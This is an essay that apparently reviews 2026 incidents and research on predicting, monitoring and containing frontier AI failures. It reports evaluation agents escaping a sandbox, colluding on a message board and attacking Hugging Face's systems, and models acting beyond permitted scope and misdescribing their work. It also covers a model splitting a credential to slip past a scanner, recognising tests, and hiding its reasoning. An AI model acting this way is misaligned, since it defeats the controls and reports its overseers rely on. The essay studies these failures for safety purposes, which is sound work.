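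They also forecast whether a model would choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions, varying the instructions that tell the model its job, such as health assistant or salesman. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test sample had made the bad choice the likelier one. Answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what an agent does with real work and tools.

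Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most about a thousand times the sample size, because they needed to know the right answer to grade the forecast. The straight line may continue to the billions of queries a popular model receives each day, but nobody has checked.

Their method also needs a sample of the queries that people will actually send. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a different problem, how to measure the risk of a single query with less computation. Its method makes the model more likely to give harmful answers, so that they turn up often enough to count, and then corrects for the change. For example, if the altered model gives a certain answer a thousand times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. Developers still have to guess which queries people will send.

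### Models that recognise a test

All of these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and give two reasons it may fail. Attackers can change their requests after seeing how the model responds, and users may use a more capable model in new settings. Developers can partly address this problem by drawing their tests from recent use, as long as future use is similar.

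A model may also respond differently because its input looks like a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, versus 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

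Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and there is some evidence that it does. In Anthropic's work with the Jacobian lens, described in the previous section, removing the internal signs that a model had recognised a test sometimes brought out malicious behaviour. Großmann cites a 2026 study by Deckenbach and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety tests, so their scores improved although nobody had trained them to be safer. He also cites Kale and colleagues (2026), who found that monitoring becomes less reliable when agents know they are being watched.

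More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then only 1,000 of the 10,000 clean tests provide evidence of how it behaves in use, and the bound rises from 30,000 failures a day to 300,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests put no limit on its failure rate in use. Developers can't correct the bound unless they know how often the model recognises a test, and its output won't necessarily reveal when it does.

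### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an evaluation called ExploitGym, which measures whether AI agents can break into software through a particular flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and expected each to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had "tested and validated" this sandbox.

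The isolation failed. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face's systems. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for information about how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked.

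Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could have completed. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack came from those 198. Agents also predicted their evaluators' system badly. They had found a way to work out the required answers without breaking into the software, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the answers they already had would have passed.

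Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day its staff connected the activity to Hugging Face. But in late May, one internal team had already seen an agent use a message board and agents reach the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June that staff traced to agents using the message board. They decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the staff who repaired the damage wiped the message board without understanding what it was.

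Some OpenAI employees knew about the message board in May, but the managers who handled the outage in July did not. Saying that OpenAI didn't know is therefore too simple, because people in a company know different things. An email might have been enough to inform the managers, since no theorem about undecidable programs or chaotic systems prevented them from knowing.

Other parts of the incident were harder to foresee. The agents got out of the sandbox by combining several previously unknown software flaws, so testing it against known attacks would not have revealed the route. But researchers have reported for at least a decade that systems trained on rewards find unintended ways to earn them. A careful developer could have predicted that some agents given impossible tasks would try to cheat, but not how they would do it.

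When OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the model mainly responsible, it found that forbidden communication between agents and attempts to probe the limits of their environment had both become more common as training went on. OpenAI says its system for monitoring agents' written reasoning, which it wasn't running on these evaluations, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI had by then improved the monitoring with examples from the incident. Still, it suggests that some of the missing information was in records nobody had read.

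The incident also violates both assumptions behind the rule of three. The agents' failures were far from independent, since one agent left a request for help and within a few hours more than 50 others had found the message board and joined in. Testing ten thousand agents one at a time would not have shown what 1,200 of them would do together. The evaluation was also more dangerous than ordinary use, because OpenAI had left out safeguards that protect its public products. In OpenAI's later tests of the model with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, attempts to break into infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

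Even after the event, people don't fully know what happened. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They had to hand much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

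Other companies had similar surprises. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their own models had broken into real systems during testing. OpenAI had another surprise on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, a monitor raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI hadn't predicted this escape either, though it noticed it much faster than before.

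After July, OpenAI reduced the number of connections through which models might reach the internet, keeping some for purposes such as logging. It then had AI agents look for weaknesses in the remaining services, and they found some "in almost every one", according to the company's statement in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. On 23 October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would train without any internet access (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

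### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The company had found the problem in its own tests. Mint, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately described what it had done. The model had also become better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to get a model to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted limits.

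This case is more encouraging than the one in July because OpenAI found the fault early enough to withhold the model, but it is weaker evidence of foresight. The company had presumably trained the model to respect its users' limits at least as well as the previous version did, and discovered only through testing that the model fell short. The tests did not show the cause, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* notes that OpenAI still planned to investigate why the new model was worse.

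GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, shows how much the behaviour of successive models can differ. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it in simulated networks without OpenAI's usual safeguards. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, but AISI used a smaller set of tests for that model, and a small number of runs without an attack is weak evidence. Fifty such runs, for example, would be consistent with an attack rate of 6%.

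AISI added that the model's awareness of the simulation may have influenced what it did. This could have raised or lowered the rate of attacks. A model that treats its targets as imaginary might attack them more freely than real ones, while a model that suspects someone is grading its conduct might hold back. In some runs, GPT-6 Astra noted that an action was outside its permitted scope and then went ahead because it judged the action harmless. The 29.2% reliably describes how the model behaved in AISI's simulations, but using it to predict behavior on real networks requires knowing which effect was stronger.

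In November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as meant for complex professional projects such as building financial models. Trial runs on a copy predict a model's behavior on long tasks like these less reliably than they predict its single answers.

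## How can engineers build safely what they cannot fully predict?

Engineers have for centuries built things they couldn't fully predict. Steam boilers killed thousands of people before anyone could make them reasonably safe, while the first nuclear reactor started up without hurting anyone. The reactor's builders couldn't predict everything about it, but they could calculate the quantity its safety depended on.

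### Boilers and the first reactor

Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, more than a century before Sadi Carnot published a theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. Newcomen's engine used steam at little more than atmospheric pressure. Around 1800, Richard Trevithick and others turned to high-pressure steam, which gave more power from a smaller machine but could burst the boiler. After one of his boilers exploded at Greenwich in 1803 and killed several men, Trevithick added a second safety valve and a lead plug that melted if the water ran low. Explosions continued, and the worst destroyed the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* in 1865, killing more than 1,100 people.

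Thermodynamics, the science that grew out of Carnot's work, did little to end the explosions. It explains how efficient an engine can be, but a boiler bursts when its wall is too weak for the pressure inside. The stress in the wall of a thin cylinder is

σ = pr/t

where p is the pressure, r is the radius and t is the thickness of the wall. The calculation is easy, but engineers often didn't know how strong a particular iron plate was, how far it had rusted, or whether somebody had tied down the safety valve to get more power. Inspectors, insurers and makers of better steel dealt with these problems over several decades. After an explosion killed 58 people at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in 1905, the state wrote detailed boiler rules, and American engineers published a national code a few years later.

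Enrico Fermi's team couldn't learn from explosions, because they were building their reactor under the stands of a sports ground in Chicago. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei. Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. If k is below 1, a neutron from outside starts a chain that dies out after producing, on average,

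1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

neutrons in all, counting the original one. That is 10 neutrons when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the reaction keeps itself going and physicists call the reactor critical.

The neutron count therefore climbs steeply before a reactor becomes critical, which gave the team a measurable warning. They stacked graphite and uranium in layers, counted neutrons as they went, and calculated that the pile would become critical at about the 57th layer. It did so on 2 December 1942, with 57 layers. Physicists also knew that a little over half a per cent of the neutrons come out seconds after the nucleus splits. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than that fraction, the reaction needs these late neutrons to grow, so it grows slowly enough for people to control.

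Fermi still arranged several ways to stop the reaction. One control rod would drop automatically if the neutron count rose too high, another hung from a rope that a man stood ready to cut with an axe, and three men stood above the pile, ready to pour on a cadmium solution, which absorbs neutrons. That morning the automatic rod dropped because its threshold was too low.

The physicists' calculations for the first large reactor at Hanford, in Washington State, covered only the problems they had thought of. When the reactor started up in September 1944, it shut itself down within about a day. It was producing xenon-135, which absorbs neutrons far more strongly than anyone had expected. Earlier reactors had run at too low a power for anyone to notice the effect. The original design had 1,500 tubes for uranium, but engineers at the chemical company DuPont had insisted on 2,004 in case something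 went wrong. Operators overcame the effect of the xenon by filling the extra tubes with uranium.

### Restrictions and margins

The safest course is to build only what one can analyse, as the team behind the seL4 kernel did. This works if the restricted system can still do its job. Gumbau Mezquita considers several ways to restrict an AI system, such as blocking unsafe actions, demanding a proof with each program, limiting how far ahead the system plans, and isolating it from the world. He argues that each sacrifices the system's freedom to change itself, the speed of checking, or the exactness of the guarantee. A company that wants to sell a fast, general-purpose system will find any of these losses hard to accept.

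Designers can restrict a network's surroundings more easily than the network itself. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the sandboxes and virtual machines around the models that the company now trains offline. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to escape so that staff can find gaps in these barriers. Such restrictions help only if they withstand the system's own abilities, and OpenAI's sandbox failed to do so in July.

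A safety margin makes a structure stronger than the calculation requires. Suppose a boiler has a radius of 75 cm, a wall 1 cm thick and a pressure of 1 megapascal, about ten times that of the atmosphere. The stress in the wall is 75 megapascals. If the steel breaks at 375 megapascals, the boiler has a factor of safety of 5, which the first American code required. The margin allows for weak plates and some rust, although nobody can predict which boilers will have them. But the designer needs to know the range of possible pressures, because a factor of 5 would not protect a boiler whose pressure might rise a hundredfold.

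According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before a model crosses each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

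They favour perplexity as their gauge, together with other evaluations. Perplexity is another way of stating the loss, which developers can forecast well. A loss of 3 bits per token is a perplexity of 2³, or 8, as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that values from different laboratories are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Fermi also knew that the reaction would sustain itself at k = 1, whereas there is no known perplexity at which a model becomes dangerous, so nobody can say how large a margin is.

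### Three checks and a shared cause

Engineers also use redundancy, so that one failure isn't enough to cause an accident. Suppose three checks each miss 1 fault in 100. If the checks fail independently, all three miss the same fault with probability (1/100)³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that some shared cause defeats all three checks at once in 1 case in 1,000. The probability of a miss becomes

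0.001 + 0.999 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.001001

or about 1,001 in a million. The shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. A fourth check with the same weakness would catch only about one more fault in a million, while halving the frequency of the shared cause would halve the number of misses. The nuclear plant at Fukushima had 13 emergency generators, and the tsunami of 2011 knocked out all but one.

AI companies rely heavily on redundancy. OpenAI says that if one layer of protection fails, the others can prevent harm, limit it, or raise an alert. But monitors built from similar models may miss the same problems, and a capable system can also look for gaps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked the attempt when it recognised a login credential in the model's code. The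 model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and joined them as the program ran, so that the scanner never read it whole.

A system that searches for gaps in its checks breaks the assumption of independence more seriously than an ordinary shared cause does. Rust doesn't spread faster in the places inspectors skip, so their average miss rate is a fair guide to how often rust will get past them. But a system that searches may find the one fault in a thousand that no check catches, and then use it every time.

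Developers can try to keep some checks independent of what the system learns. If training penalises a model for admitting in its written reasoning that it plans to cheat, the model may learn to leave the admission out and cheat anyway. Großmann cites a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which such training could encourage concealment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the model's reasoning from the automatic graders used in training. The reasoning then remains useful as evidence of the model's plans, though a model might still learn to hide them for other reasons.

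### Releasing in steps

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few people first and to more people only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a flaw harms one user in 50,000. If the developer starts with 1,000 users and multiplies the number by ten at each stage, the flaw will probably show up by the time there are 100,000 users, having harmed about two of them. Releasing the system to 100 million people at once would harm about 2,000.

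In 2026, a few OpenAI employees were using a model that could work on its own for long periods, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. When the company replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be minor. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

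The attack on Hugging Face, however, began before any release, and AISI warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now appear during development. The stages therefore have to start with the first training runs.

People also need to be able to recover from the failures that occur at each stage. They can recover from a wrong answer, or from a deleted file if somebody kept a copy. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) addresses a different kind of harm, and one of its criteria is that a risk be "instantaneous or irremediable". If a system helps somebody release a dangerous pathogen, limiting the system to a thousand users doesn't limit the harm to those users. For capabilities at its highest level, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

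### Watching and stopping

When designers can't predict a failure, they can still try to notice it early. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described how OpenAI does this. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models.

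Monitoring is hardest when failures are rare. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a day and ten involve a serious violation. A monitor that catches 99% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks will raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and about ten real ones. Automated investigators can discard many false alarms, but they can also discard a real one. Staff who have seen a thousand false alarms may also dismiss a real one, as happened with an alert before the Hugging Face attack.

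A warning is useful only if people can act on it in time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Its teams are then expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company has since built a "control room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If these August targets still apply, an hour might pass before anyone gives that order, whereas Fermi's automatic rod didn't depend on a human decision.

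A company must also be willing to accept the delay that stopping causes. After an agent reached the internet on 20 September, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It could do this because the models were running on its own computers. If a system had copied itself to machines elsewhere, or had already persuaded somebody to do something harmful, OpenAI could not have undone that by halting the models on its own computers.

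### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed combining several of these methods with mathematical proof, an approach they called "guaranteed safe AI". A system would come with a world model, which describes mathematically how its actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier would then check a proof that the system meets the specification in that model, or that the probability of a violation stays below some limit.

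For example, an AI system might control the gates of a dam. The world model would describe rainfall, the river and the gates, and the specification might require the water downstream to stay below four metres. A powerful AI could do the difficult work of finding a proof that the chance of exceeding that level is less than one in a million per year, and the verifier could check it. Unlike a set of tests, the proof would cover storms that have never occurred, if the model allows for them.

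The British research agency ARIA has since funded a programme to develop this approach. Some of the later work on proof described above is similar in spirit, such as McCann's gatekeeper and the machines Melo and colleagues want to build from verified parts.

Großmann objects that the guarantee depends on the world model, and that people are unlikely to have an accurate enough model of open and changing environments. The arithmetic is similar to that of the three checks. If there is a 1% chance that the model of the dam is missing something that could cause a flood, then a proof that floods are one-in-a-million events doesn't justify anything close to that level of confidence. An agent that negotiates contracts would be harder to model than a dam, because the model would have to include how people respond to what the agent writes.

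Defenders could reply that every bridge depends on a model of wind and traffic, and that the model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers can make it cover a wide range of possibilities and prove that the bridge is safe in all of them. A written model also gives critics something specific to criticize. This reply works well for dams, power grids and other systems whose possible disturbances people can list, but it largely fails for general-purpose agents.

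### Safety cases

Most AI companies build systems without first proving them safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

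In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, saying that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any run that trains an advanced model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

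OpenAI's September guidelines for training frontier models call for evidence of how aligned the model is, how well it is contained and how well people can monitor it. They also call for staff to write down dissenting views and to imagine in advance how the training run might go wrong. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would each have a veto, and the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time. The guidelines didn't cover deployment, but by November the company required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

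In that month OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine four claims, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists roughly as follows:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion.
- The model has not attempted subversion while employees were using it.
- If it did plan subversion, its reasoning would be detectable.

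These four reasons for confidence partly share a cause of failure. If a model could hide its reasoning and recognise tests, it might behave well in the tests and conceal any attempts during use. The second and third claims would then appear true even if they were false. Only the evidence about training would be reasonably independent, and inferring a goal from training is hard, as the section on trained networks showed.

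In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026), Austin Long, who studies safety assurance at the University of York, explains that engineers making such an argument must normally draw a boundary around the system and state the conditions in which it will operate. They usually consider its intended use and leave out deliberate attacks. For a boiler, the boundary might include the safety valve, and the conditions would include a maximum pressure. Long argues that anyone who tries this with a highly capable AI soon runs into unsolved scientific problems. An agent that writes and runs new programs can extend itself beyond the boundary, its users may ask for almost anything, and the system itself may carry out the kind of deliberate attack that the analysis leaves out.

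In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Alek Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project accepts that companies should slow down but opposes using safety cases to decide when. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. He adds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. With so much pressure to continue, he expects auditors to approve weak arguments, which would let companies carry on as before.

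If Westover is right that nobody can make a good case, an honest auditor would reject every dangerous model and the rule would amount to a stop. His objection is really about whether auditors would be free to be honest. Outside access is relevant here. In September, Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the November agreements fall short of that pledge. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

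Mowshowitz supports the September guidelines. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, he writes that carrying out every item would be a great improvement but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. For present models, even an incomplete safety case can be useful, because people must state their assumptions before they learn the result.

### Whether to go ahead

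Yudkowsky and Soares want all work towards superintelligence to stop. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of their book, describes how they compare alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. A fault in a probe may appear only after launch, when nobody can repair it. A nuclear reaction can grow faster than its operators can respond. In computer security, an intelligent attacker looks for the case the defenders forgot, and a superintelligence might itself be the attacker.

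Their strongest argument is that an AI people can test without risking everyone's lives differs, for that reason, from one that could kill everyone. Even if a method has made many weak systems safe, its first real trial will be on a system powerful enough to kill everyone, where a failure would leave no second chance.

Kraus answers that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect such a sharp divide between weak systems and dangerous ones. If abilities grow gradually, each generation of AI could help people make the next one safe. The Hanford reactor gives some support to both sides. It was a larger version of something physicists already understood, yet it behaved in a way that no smaller reactor had revealed. But it failed by shutting down, and the engineers had left enough margin in the design to fix it. Gradual progress makes each step smaller, but it doesn't guarantee that unexpected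 effects will be harmless.

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to monitor advanced chips and end research that could lead to superintelligence. They don't think the stop has to last forever, because they believe people could eventually develop a science good enough to do the work safely. They say on If Anyone Builds It that whether intelligence is understandable matters mainly for deciding what to do after a stop, since a machine that nobody could ever understand could still kill everyone. They give no precise test for when the science would be ready. One reasonable sign would be that engineers could, like Fermi, calculate where the danger begins and then confirm the calculation while approaching that point from the safe side.

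Roman Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. He doubts people could ever control a superintelligence, so he thinks they should never build one, though he favours narrow AI tools. He has compared the hope of lasting control to a perpetual motion machine. The best argument for his view is that control has to last. If there is a 1% chance each year of losing it irreversibly, the chance of keeping it for a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%, and over longer periods it falls towards zero.

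This conclusion depends on the yearly risk staying about the same. If it started at 1% and halved every year, the total risk over all future years would be less than 2%. Yampolskiy would presumably reply that nobody has shown how to make the yearly risk fall, and that people who want to build such a machine should have to show this first. That demand is reasonable, but neither it nor his theoretical arguments, discussed earlier, establish that nobody could ever meet it.

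Großmann rejects the assumption that anyone could solve alignment once and for all, whether before or after a stop. People's values change, and AI systems may help to change them. Agents that each behave well alone can also behave badly together. His example is AI agents that flood a public office with applications. Each may be permissible, but the office relied on applications taking time to write. He concludes that companies and public institutions should keep monitoring the effects of AI and adapting to them, and that the people who deploy agents should remain accountable. Waiting for a complete solution could delay measures that are already necessary.

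Continuous management is good advice for harms that build up slowly, but it is less helpful for a harm that nobody could reverse, because it depends on people still being around to correct each mistake. Großmann himself warns that a single failure can spread from one system to many others, which makes it harder to assume there will be time to correct it.

The laboratories mostly want to proceed in steps and learn from each one. Their best argument is that some failures can be discovered only by building and using the systems. They also accept some limits. In August OpenAI wrote that its safety standards "must stay ahead" of the risks and that it had slowed its work to meet them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company as saying that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, "unless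 and until it can be done safely".

Engineers can learn from building in steps, as OpenAI did when it changed much of its training system after the July incident. But a failed step may harm outsiders who had not agreed to take part, such as Hugging Face. A company that profits from the next step is also poorly placed to judge whether it has learned enough from the last one.

In his debate with Yudkowsky, Wolfram argued that people will have to accept some unpredictability if they want computational power. He points out that they already live with nature, which they can't fully predict or control. But they do so partly by estimating how strong winds and how high rivers are likely to get, and building to withstand more than that. Unlike a storm, an AI might also study the safeguards built against it.
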